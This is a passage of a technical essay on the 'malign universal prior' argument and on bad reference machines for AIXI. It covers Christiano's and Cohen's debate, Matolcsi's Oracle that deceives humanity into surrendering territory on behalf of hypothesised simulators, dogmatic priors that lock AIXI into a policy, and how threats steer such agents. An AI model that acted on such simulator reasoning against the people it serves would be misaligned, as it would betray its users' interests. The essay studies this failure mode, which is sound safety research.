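The million bytes are harder to accept. Xu reasons that the data would have to show that someone is using the prior, with a particular reference machine, for an important decision. He concludes that the surviving programs are at least a million bytes long, and that nearly all of those bytes are available for making the inhabitants' universe more suitable. But a shorter program can compute a million bytes of data. The random bits in the data aren't available for this either, since every program needs them. In the robot example, the number of bits available is at most the 84,000 needed for location and read-out, about a hundredth of what Xu allows.

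The last two rows make up what Christiano calls the "anthropic update". The inhabitants can ignore every universe in which nobody uses a suitable version of the prior, which saves them 20 to 30 bits, and every unimportant decision, which saves another 10. These savings are small compared with 84,000 bits, but if the camera also had a short description, they might determine whether the inhabitants can steer the predictions.

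### Cohen's first objection: the inhabitants can't see the output

The AI researcher Michael Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could control anything. The reference machine writes on an output tape that it can't read, so nothing inside the universe depends on the tape's contents. However long the inhabitants study their physics, they can't learn which events the machine prints. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable one that prints 0 in the same situation.

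In Cohen's example, the machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, each with two symbols. That makes 80 possible situations, and in each of them the machine may print 0, print 1 or print nothing. An output rule specifies which it does in each situation, so there are $3^{80}$ possible rules, or about $2^{127}$. Even highly intelligent inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would have no reason to prefer one of them.

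The only clue Cohen allows the inhabitants is their own existence. If they suppose that somebody is running their universe because its output has matched some data so far, then the best way to keep it running is to carry on as before, since a deliberate deviation would end it. They should also expect the output to depend on complicated features of their world, because a shorter program could have printed the simple ones. They therefore couldn't control the output by setting aside an unimportant part of their world, and would have to change things that the rest of their civilisation cares about.

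Christiano answers that nobody needs to run the universe. The prior is a mathematical object that gives each program its weight whether or not anyone runs it, so the inhabitants don't need to fear being shut down. He is also considering read-out rules that haven't printed anything yet, just as the program for the robot's camera prints nothing until the camera exists.

His main reply is that the camera is harder to pick up than the inhabitants' message. Let f be the weighted share of read-out rules that would pick up the message, and c the share that would pick up the robot's camera. Cohen has shown that f is small, but the odds between the two programs depend on f/c, and c may be far smaller. If f were $2^{-100}$ and c were $2^{-1000}$, the inhabitants would almost always be wrong about the output, but the rules that picked up their message would still have $2^{900}$ times the weight of those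 that picked up the camera. The uncertainty about 0 and 1 halves both shares, so it doesn't change the ratio.

The inhabitants can also use many channels at once. Christiano suggests bursts of particles at unprecedented energies, patterns of star-sized clumps of matter, a quadrillion cameras, or the region where the universe began. They can ignore any read-out rule they can't affect. A robot's camera, by contrast, was built by people who weren't thinking about read-out rules, and its record might be a pattern of magnetised spots on a moving disk. The camera's address could be shorter because it comes earlier in history and less is going on in the world around it, but Christiano thinks both advantages are small.

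Cohen also finds it strange that rational agents would risk anything on a guess that is nearly certain to be wrong, or would pursue a minor aim with a probability of 1% instead of giving it up. Christiano has a good answer to the second point. Suppose the inhabitants' program has 1,000 times the weight of the physics program, which gives it 99.9% of the posterior. If the inhabitants tried to steer the predictions in only half of all cases, the ratio would fall to 500 and their share to 99.8%. They would use half the resources and lose almost none of their influence.

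The reply succeeds against the objection as Cohen states it, because not knowing the output puts a limit on f but not on c. It doesn't establish that f is larger than c, since nobody has calculated either.

### Cohen's second objection: the same search without inhabitants

A program could also do directly what the inhabitants do. It could search possible universes for data streams that important decisions depend on, choose one with a probability that reflects its universe's simplicity, and print it. The camera would get the same short address, "a data stream that matters to someone who uses this prior", and the program would contain nobody with a motive to alter the predictions. If this program is the shortest, the posterior favours the true physics after all, combined with a better address for the camera.

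Christiano replies that describing the prior in its own language takes far more code than describing a universe in which life evolves. Even simple interpreters, programs that run other programs, are much longer than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. Cohen thinks the inhabitants face the same overhead, because they too have to run the search on whatever their physics provides. Universes that organise themselves into simple computers may also be as common as universes that organise themselves into life.

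Cohen then estimated each step. His ranges are 50% intervals for the figure he would settle on after an hour's thought.

| Step | Point estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with preferences emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to write the data of important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
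| All five steps | 96 | |
| The same search, programmed directly | 30 | 18–100 |

Both programs need the same number of bits to select the robot's camera from among the important data streams, so this step doesn't affect the comparison. On Cohen's point estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight. These estimates are intuitions, and the range for the third step alone is twice as wide as the 66-bit gap.

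Christiano would replace the first three steps with one. A program could search many possible worlds for the kind of pattern that inhabitants would build to attract such a search, then read out what they had written there. The builders would choose the pattern that is easiest to describe, so he thinks it extremely likely that it takes fewer bits to describe than an important prediction does. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits and lowered his estimate for the third step from 40 bits to 25. But he said the program would also need code to choose between conflicting messages and to turn a physical pattern into symbols. His first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

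Cohen and Christiano therefore disagree about whether "a data stream worth influencing" or "a message that someone has made easy to find" has the shorter description. A difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, but no one knows how to write either program. The two disagree less about motives. Cohen's last two steps add up to 20 bits, or one civilisation in a million, which Christiano calls surprisingly low but not indefensible.

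### Rival civilisations, computing power and channels

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in opposite directions, their efforts may cancel, and if they foresee this they may not try. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision may have most of the influence. If a hundred universes were equally simple, each civilisation could try with a probability of 1%, or they could agree on a compromise. Cancelling wouldn't restore good predictions. If the true probability of a symbol is 99% and half of the manipulated weight is on each side, the predictor assigns the symbol 50%.

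Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, but the inhabitants have to simulate other universes with resources they could use for something else. Xu argues that the same simulations serve many targets, and that universes with abundant computing power can easily simulate simpler ones. How much computing power the project would take depends on how sensitive the important decisions are to fine historical detail. One defence Xu considers relies on the difficulty of simulating such detail, and uses precise historical data to determine the reference machine. Nobody could then work out which version of the prior we use without simulating that history, but the defence fails against any universe that can do so easily.

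The inhabitants may also be unable to control the simplest channels. A rule that samples a cell from the first moment prints a long stretch of output before any life exists to control it. A later start may add only a few bits, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions, and a rule for the robot's camera needs a starting time too. The rule could also wait for a trigger, such as a short pattern unlikely to occur naturally, which would give the inhabitants as long as they liked to prepare. A cell that the rule samples at every tick may change too fast for any machine to control. The inhabitants would then use the simplest channel they can control, and they could compute the whole message before sending any of it.

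The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants can affect Solomonoff's prior, but they can't work out how they want to affect it. Their universe is computable and the prior isn't, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use an approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow, so the inhabitants couldn't affect the approximation.

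The inhabitants also face a problem of self-reference if they simulate a predictor that in turn runs their own universe. The innermost copy of their universe always lags behind the original, so by the time it reaches the point at which the predictor reads the output, the inhabitants are long past that point.

One reply is that influencing a choice doesn't require a perfect simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. The camera's record up to the first important decision also may not depend on the predictor, in which case the inhabitants can compute that part without simulating the predictor. After that decision, they would have to rely on approximate reasoning. nostalgebraist doubts that small approximation errors would have small effects in a system that refers to itself, and nobody has shown that they would. To steer AIXI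 itself, the inhabitants would have to care about worlds that contain an uncomputable agent.

### Matolcsi's simpler version

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks Solomonoff's prior is largely a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, he imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Aliens demand territory, and people ask the Oracle whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the president would approve of having fought it.

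But the Oracle reasons that simulating a lone Oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, so some civilisations might run millions of such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason this way. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It then considers what the simulators are likely to want, and finds that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are. It therefore expects the simulators to show presidential approval if it recommends giving in, and disapproval if it recommends war. The Oracle predicts accordingly, and humanity surrenders territory to benefit simulators who may not exist.

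In this version the simulators gain their influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's they may run only one, in a universe and at a place with short descriptions. Matolcsi sees no other difference between the arguments. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many Oracles of both kinds, so comparing them requires some system of weights, and Solomonoff's prior provides one.

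Matolcsi thinks people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision in the real world may determine what happens to a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a small simulation affects hardly anything, so people who weight each possibility by what is at stake will mostly act as if they were in the real world. For example, Matolcsi thinks there is a fair chance that he is in a brief simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing it, because the money would be worthless if he won.

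This remedy works for someone who cares about the world, but AIXI can't use it because it maximises the sum of its rewards. A reward of 1 counts the same whether it comes from a real universe or from a cell in the Game of Life.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who later examined AIXI's failures of embeddedness with Hutter, used to reject the argument. He thought that if Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and nobody is being attacked. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he now thinks the prior is mistaken here. A predictor that uses it doesn't assign a high probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts, although we know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. Since the prior doesn't favour robots over clouds of dust, specifying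 that the predictor is attached to a robot takes many bits.

Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. Adversaria simulates only decision makers, so a program that reads data from one of its simulations can leave out part of the description "attached to something intelligent". The physics program must include the whole description, but the Adversaria program must include Adversaria's own laws. Wyeth can't say which program is longer, but he doubts that Adversaria's advantage could be large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that contains Adversaria's laws can describe intelligence briefly. The shortest full description of intelligence therefore can't be much longer than those laws.

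Wei Dai proposed a comparison in which Adversaria runs a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria and both worlds have the same laws, so the laws don't favor either one. Each replica needs a starting state and an address about as long as the original's, so together the replicas should get far more weight than the original. As with copied observers, this holds if the addresses are plain coordinates, but not if the program finds the replicas by a search.

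Kosoy makes the same point with a fable in a review of Xu's post. A being wakes in a chalk circle, and seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands that world better than they do, but can't explain why it is the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Its best explanation is that simulators elsewhere are interested in its point of view, so it tries to please them. Kosoy concludes that the problem threatens any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own percepts, not only one that uses Solomonoff's prior. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's alternative, removes the read-out rule from the hypotheses, and with it most of the description length that the simulators could save.

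One reader answered that no argument about distant simulators would persuade him to stab his family, and that an AI could stop and ask whenever its lines of reasoning conflicted. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and that one that tolerated some conflict would side with the simulators, because their hypothesis would be more probable by an astronomical factor.

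Wyeth lists what would have to be true for the attack to succeed. Adversaria must meet these conditions:

- It has a short program.
- Intelligent life evolves there, since a program that spelled out what intelligence is could use the definition to find the predictor directly.
- This happens fairly early, because very late times may have long addresses.
- Its inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
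- They have a great deal of computing power.
- They can coordinate with any rivals, although computable civilisations may find it hard to reason about one another.

Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. The last condition matters for a practical predictor, but the exact prior contains Adversaria's program whether or not anybody has thought of it.

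Wyeth no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. He compares the argument to telling someone who believes that minds are separate from matter, "I think, therefore God exists." A thinking being would be less surprising in a world whose maker took an interest in thinking beings. On this view, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior gives the argument more weight than we would, because it doesn't expect to be running inside a robot.

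### How the error bound allows it

The error bound allows the inhabitants to manipulate the predictor, because a program can have a very low average error and still be wrong when they choose. A reader of Wyeth's post made this point about the inhabitants' programs, in reply to another reader who had objected that the bound rules out manipulation. They were discussing a version of the prior with limits on program length and running time.

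In the robot example, the predictor's total loss can exceed the physics program's by at most 100,000 bits. Suppose that at each important moment, programs with 99.9% of the weight deviate together. The predictor then gives the actual symbol a probability of about one in a thousand, so it loses about 10 bits, and every program that deviated drops out of the posterior. The physics program remains, along with programs whose inhabitants were waiting for a later occasion, and these can still outweigh it. The bound allows about 10,000 such failures. An initial advantage of $2^{83{,}680}$ over the physics program, shrinking by a factor of 1,000 each time, would last for about 8,400 failures. The camera delivers ten million bits every second, so a predictor could be wrong 8,400 times in a year and still have an excellent average.

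The failures have to end. Wyeth observes that a program for a simulated Predictoria has to specify, directly or indirectly, when Adversaria intervenes. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, for the same reason that the programs that switch from coin flips to heads have a finite total weight. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But the complexity of a typical moment grows so slowly that the worry could last for many years, and it would be greatest around the most important decisions.

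### What AIXI would do

A simple universe that serves as an environment for AIXI also needs a rule for where and how AIXI's actions enter it, just as the robot's physics program needs a rule for turning commands into motor currents. These actions give the inhabitants evidence they lacked in Cohen's version. They still can't see the output tape, but they might notice a cell that changes in ways their laws don't explain. They could then infer that an outside agent is acting on their universe and watch what it does.

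AIXI, unlike the Oracle, doesn't have to speculate about what simulators want. Its action rule already adds up what every program would return for every sequence of actions. Suppose AIXI can keep control of a factory or hand it over, with 1,000 steps remaining. In the ordinary physics program, keeping control brings a reward of 1 per step and handing over brings nothing. In the inhabitants' program it is the other way round. If their share of the posterior is v and the rest belongs to ordinary physics, then

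$$\text{hand over: }1000\,v,\qquad \text{keep control: }1000\,(1-v).$$

With v at 99.9%, AIXI compares 999 with 1 and hands over the factory. When the first reward fails to arrive, the inhabitants' program drops out of the posterior. The failed prediction adds about 10 bits to AIXI's prediction loss, but by then AIXI has also lost the factory.

Some readers of Wyeth's post hoped that a better decision theory would help. An agent could resolve never to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Others objected that an agent has to choose based on its beliefs, which the simulators have influenced. AIXI can't adopt such a policy in any case, because its action rule takes the weights of the environments as given. Xu raises the related possibility that civilisations everywhere will see the danger and stop using the prior, which would leave nobody to manipulate, but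 AIXI can't stop using it.

Threats can work better than promises. A comment under Wyeth's post points out that a threat may stay credible for longer, because the agent tests it only by disobeying. Suppose the robot earns 10 units per trip by its usual route and would earn 11 by a shortcut. In the inhabitants' program, the usual route also earns 10, but taking the shortcut earns nothing on that trip or any later one. With N trips remaining, the usual route is worth 10N and the shortcut 11N(1 − v), so AIXI avoids the shortcut whenever v is above 1/11, however many trips remain. While the robot keeps to its usual route, both programs predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change and AIXI never finds out that the shortcut was safe.

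## When the reference machine is badly chosen

A short program on the reference machine for an environment in which the shortcut ends all reward is enough to keep the robot on its usual route, even if no one has threatened it. The definition of a universal machine allows such a program to be short, because it requires only that the machine can simulate every other machine.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows that a universal machine can give an arbitrary string a high probability. If s is a string of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives it a probability of only about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine can be built that prints s whenever its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, it skips the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can run every ordinary program with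 a 1 added in front, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

### What a predictor can lose

The invariance theorem limits the damage for a predictor. Let U and V be universal machines, and let c be the length of a compiler, a piece of code that makes U behave exactly like V. Any program for V then becomes a program for U when we put the compiler in front of it, so for every string x

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x).$$

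The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. The inequality for M is dominance again, in Troiani and Murfet's form, with a universal machine in place of a single model. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* interprets the constant factor as the probability of guessing a compiler.

A predictor that uses U therefore loses at most c bits more in total than one that uses V, however long the data run. On Müller's odd machine the difference is at most one bit. The predictor initially gives s a high probability, but the first symbol that differs from s corrects this.

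A larger bias takes more data to undo. Suppose two worlds, A and B, have programs of equal length on an ordinary machine, and a biased machine has an instruction that shortens B's program by 1,000 bits. On the biased machine, B's prior weight is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, times A's. If the data come from A, how long B stays ahead depends on how much worse B predicts the data. The robot's camera sends ten million bits per second, as before.

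| Extra loss of B per observed bit | Data needed to make the odds even | Camera time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 10,000 bits | A thousandth of a second |
| 0.01 bits | 100,000 bits | A hundredth of a second |
| A millionth of a bit | 1 billion bits | 100 seconds |
| None | No amount | Never |

The bias disappears as soon as a symbol occurs to which B assigned probability zero. The predictor loses about 1,000 bits at that symbol but makes only one wrong prediction. If B makes exactly the same predictions as A, the bias lasts but is harmless.

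### The dogmatic prior

AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. They call their main construction the dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy π and any universal prior ξ over environments.
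2. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Mix the two, with $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$ for some small positive number ε.

The mixture ξ′ still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a universal prior too, and some reference machine produces it.

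The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent has always followed π and the value of continuing to follow π under ξ is above ε, π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The proof is short. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Continuing with π has the same value in both, and that value is above ε. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

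For example, suppose there are two levers, π always pulls the left one, ε is 1/20, and a single ordinary environment replaces ξ.

| Environment | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/40 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Punishing | 1/2 | 0.1 until the first pull of the right lever, then 0 | 0, on that pull and all later ones |

The odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. With 1,000 pulls remaining, AIXI expects 100 units from the left lever. The right lever would bring 900 units with probability 1/21 and otherwise nothing, for an expected total of about 43. So AIXI pulls left and receives 0.1. Both environments give this reward for pulling left, so the odds remain 20 to 1. If the ordinary environment is the real one, AIXI earns 100 units when it could have had 900.

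More time doesn't help. In the earlier example with levers, a failed trial lost only one pull. Here it would also lose all later rewards, so the possible loss from exploring grows as fast as the possible gain. AIXI tries the right lever only if it comes to expect less than about 0.043 per pull from the left one. An operator could fix this immediately by pulling the right lever once on AIXI's behalf and entering the result in its history.

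The compiler between the two machines can be very short. By Leike and Hutter's bound, the dogmatic machine can run any program of the original machine with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is five bits in this example. A five-bit difference has little effect on a predictor, but here it reduces AIXI's reward by eight ninths.

A dogmatic prior can even make AIXI fail at prediction. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI then follows π and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure. As soon as it expects π's next guess to be wrong, it has nothing to lose by departing from π, and the reward it then receives shows that departing isn't punished.

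A different machine leaves AIXI with no preference among policies. Suppose the agent has a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, and every program on the machine has to begin with m extra bits. Before the program sees the agent's action at step k, the machine switches it to the other action if the k-th extra bit is 1. All patterns of switches have equal weight, so AIXI expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and must be redesigned for each value of m.

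### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment ν and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy π in it. If AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, because a dogmatic prior can make it imitate a policy that scores very badly.

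We can rig the test just as easily through the choice of reference machine. Suppose the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where a given AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. This AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right machine.

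Pareto optimality is an older standard that doesn't depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. If some policy π didn't, another policy would do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies would then have to act differently after some history that both could produce. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π there, which is a contradiction. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

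Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more favourable. It describes Solomonoff's prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and says that AIXI implicitly settles the balance between exploring and exploiting. Both claims are fair once we fix a reference machine. AIXI explores exactly as much as its prior makes worthwhile, so in the lever example it doesn't explore at all.

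### Too little exploration on any machine

A better machine would remove the dogma, but AIXI would still fail to become optimal in some computable environments, however long it runs, as Laurent Orseau showed in 2010. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the same is true of any agent that maximises expected reward under a prior that gives every environment positive weight. These results refute an earlier conjecture, mentioned in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment.

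Discounting causes this because early rewards count for more, so the agent has to start using what it knows before it has explored enough. Suppose AIXI has tried the right lever several times, received nothing, and settled on a left lever that gives a reward of 0.5. If the right lever starts giving a reward of 1 after AIXI's last trial, AIXI cannot notice, because although it learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, that policy never includes the right lever.

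No policy can guarantee that its shortfall from the best possible value eventually vanishes in every computable environment. Some policies can guarantee the weaker result that their average shortfall over time goes to zero. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes two agents that achieve this by exploring more than AIXI does. Both commit to a plan for one effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all of the discounted future reward.

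Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the lever example, it draws the ordinary environment with probability 1/21, so it takes 21 draws on average to try the right lever and discover that the threat was empty.

The other agent, BayesExp, follows AIXI's policy until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It then seeks information for one effective horizon. In the example, one pull of the right lever would reveal which of the two environments is the true one, an expected gain of about 0.28 bits, so BayesExp pulls the lever once the threshold is below that.

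These guarantees hold for every reference machine, but the waiting time depends on the machine. If the punishing environment's program were 1,000 bits shorter than the true environment's, Thompson sampling would need about $2^{1000}$ draws before it tried the other lever. A third agent in the survey always acts on the simplest environment that still fits the data. It would never leave the left lever, because nothing it sees there refutes the punishing environment.

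The same exploration is disastrous if the threat is real. Suppose the right lever does end all reward. A Thompson sampler that has pulled only the left lever has the same history and posterior as before, so it still tries the right one with probability 1/21 at each draw. It has a 99% chance of trying it within 100 draws. A robot that explored this way at the top of the staircase would eventually drive off it. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

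They also doubt that the weaker guarantee is the right goal, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap. A wrecked robot gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so from then on no policy available to it would do better, and its shortfall is zero.

The Bayesian agent does become optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit and every candidate environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. An ergodic one has no traps, so no mistake cuts the agent off from any state for good. A building with a staircase isn't ergodic if a fall could disable the agent permanently.

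### The search for a natural machine

Most people would reject a machine with a built-in threat as unnatural, but naturalness is hard to define. One proposal requires short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Going by their own figures, the proposal also seems to admit some dogmatic machines. On the standard machine U, a compiler for the dogmatic machine takes at most K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, where K(U) is the length of U's shortest interpreter for itself. A policy π such as "always pull the left lever" takes very few bits, so the dogmatic machine for it is close to the standard machine in both directions.

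Müller tried to do without a standard. His odd machine can simulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the odd one. This suggests letting machines simulate one another at random. The process starts with any universal machine and feeds it random bits. Whenever the bits read so far make it behave like another universal machine, the process moves to that machine. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would measure how natural each machine is, and we could use them to average the prior over all machines.

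The process never settles, because it can move forever along an endless chain of universal machines that Müller constructs, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. He compares this to a computer virus. Stable frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but they depend on how the outputs are named. If the outputs are renamed so that every machine in such a set prints, say, 0110 where it used to print 1011, the new set works equally well and gives different probabilities. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this ambiguity, since the mathematics doesn't determine which string should stand for which object.

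A more modest approach is to trust only the results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to Müller's theory of observer states. It works for long-run predictions, where the invariance theorem applies. But it leaves almost no results about AIXI, because nearly any computable behaviour is optimal on some machine.

We could instead choose a machine on which known physics has a short description. In the robot example, the laws and initial state take 16,000 of the physics program's 100,000 bits, so building them into the machine would shorten the program by at most that much. The machine would also no longer suit the inhabitants of simple universes. But the location and read-out rule would be as long as before, so a good local model could still be shorter than the whole physics program.

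Building physics into the reference machine is a sensible way to give a robot what physicists have learned. It doesn't justify that knowledge, because someone with false beliefs about physics could build them into a machine in the same way. If the physicists' measurements also appeared in the robot's data, the robot would count the same evidence twice.

Short physics doesn't prevent dogma either. The punishing environment copies whatever ξ predicts, including correct physics, until the agent departs from π. Only the length of the extra clause that specifies the punishment can protect the agent. If this clause takes 20 bits on a better machine, the ordinary environment has about a million times the weight of the punishing one, and AIXI pulls the right lever immediately. But the machine must also make AIXI avoid the staircase before it has ever fallen down one. A good machine for an agent is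 therefore one whose prior correctly predicts the effects of untried actions, and a preference for short laws helps with this only as far as the laws determine those effects.

### Neth's dilemma

Sven Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the usual defences conflict with each other, even when the prior is used only for prediction. His first example is a string of ten zeros. On a machine that resembles an ordinary programming language, "zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". On a machine that he calls gruesome, "ten zeros, then ones" has the shorter program, so the predictor expects a one next.

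The usual reply is that the difference disappears with enough data. If we rescale the priors from any two universal machines so that probabilities add up to one, each gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so a theorem from 1962 applies. It implies that both priors assign probability 1 to their largest disagreement about the future shrinking to zero as they are updated on more of the same data. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that it gives no reason to expect another 0 after only ten 0s.

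The other standard complaint about Solomonoff's prior is that nobody can compute it. The usual reply is that we can use computable approximations, but Neth points out that these don't have to converge. Hilary Putnam's 1963 diagonal argument shows why. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor rated less likely. A program can carry out this construction, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

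Different approximations can have different blind spots. A predictor that treats everything as fair coin tosses gives probability zero to the sequence of endless zeros. Another might start with equal confidence in fair coin tosses and endless zeros. Putnam's construction gives 01000… as a blind spot for this second predictor. After twenty zeros, the coin-toss predictor still gives a one a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it about one in two million, and more zeros widen the gap. These two predictors are far cruder than any serious approximation, but every computable predictor has a blind spot of this kind.

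We could force approximations to agree by requiring them all to rule out the same events in advance. This would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting one's real, uncomputable probabilities, but he doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable probabilities.

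The dilemma shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. Two good approximations might still agree about a robot's camera data and disagree only about sequences that no camera will ever produce. For agents the difficulty arises earlier, because the convergence theorem applies only when both predictors see the same data. If one AIXI has a dogmatic prior and another doesn't, they take different actions from the first step, and neither sees the evidence that the other's actions produce.

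## A robot whose actions are already part of the physics

AIXI has to predict what untried actions would do. A program that simulates the physics of the robot's whole world can compute what happens when a wheel turns. But it also simulates the computer that controls the robot, so it already computes which way the wheels will turn. AIXI's action rule gives every environment program the chosen action as an external input. A physics program therefore has two sources for the same motor command.

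An action-ignoring program takes the motor command from its simulation of physics and never uses the action it receives as input. An override program also simulates physics, but replaces the simulated signal in the cable to the motors with the input action. The override program needs extra code to find this cable in the simulated world, follow it as the robot moves, and turn each action into voltages.

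If the robot's computer obeys the laws of physics, both programs reproduce the record perfectly, because the simulated computer issues the same commands as the real one. The robot can't find out by experiment which program is right. If it turns left to test whether it has control, the action-ignoring program has already computed that it would turn left, and both programs predict the view on the left. Their predictions differ only about what would have happened if the robot had turned right.

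### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post from 2011 at the latest, works out what this means for AIXI. His agent runs an approximation of AIXI on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire brings observations in and another carries actions out. He assumes that the universe has a short description and that the code for applying the agent's output to the outgoing wire takes 10,000 bits, which he considers optimistic. The action-ignoring program doesn't need this code, so it has $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of the override program. An agent with this posterior is almost certain that its actions make no difference.

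The action-ignoring program describes the physics correctly, because the robot's computer is a physical object whose commands follow from the laws of physics and its earlier state. Many people believe the same about their own brains and still make sensible decisions. AIXI has trouble because it compares actions by running each program with different inputs, and changing the input to an action-ignoring program does not change its output.

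### Why the belief may be harmless

A program that gives every plan the same reward adds the same amount to each plan's weighted sum, so it can't affect which plan has the highest total. Cole Wyeth makes this reply in the comments on Christiano's post. Another commenter suggests dropping all programs that don't respond to the input, which would leave AIXI's choices unchanged.

Suppose the robot is at a junction with its charger on the left. In the override program, turning left brings 10 units of reward and turning right brings nothing. The action-ignoring program has computed that the robot will turn left, so it returns 10 units whatever the input. If we set its weight to 1, the two sums are

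$$\text{left: }10+10\cdot 2^{-10{,}000},\qquad \text{right: }10+0\cdot 2^{-10{,}000}.$$

The difference is tiny, but AIXI calculates exactly and turns left.

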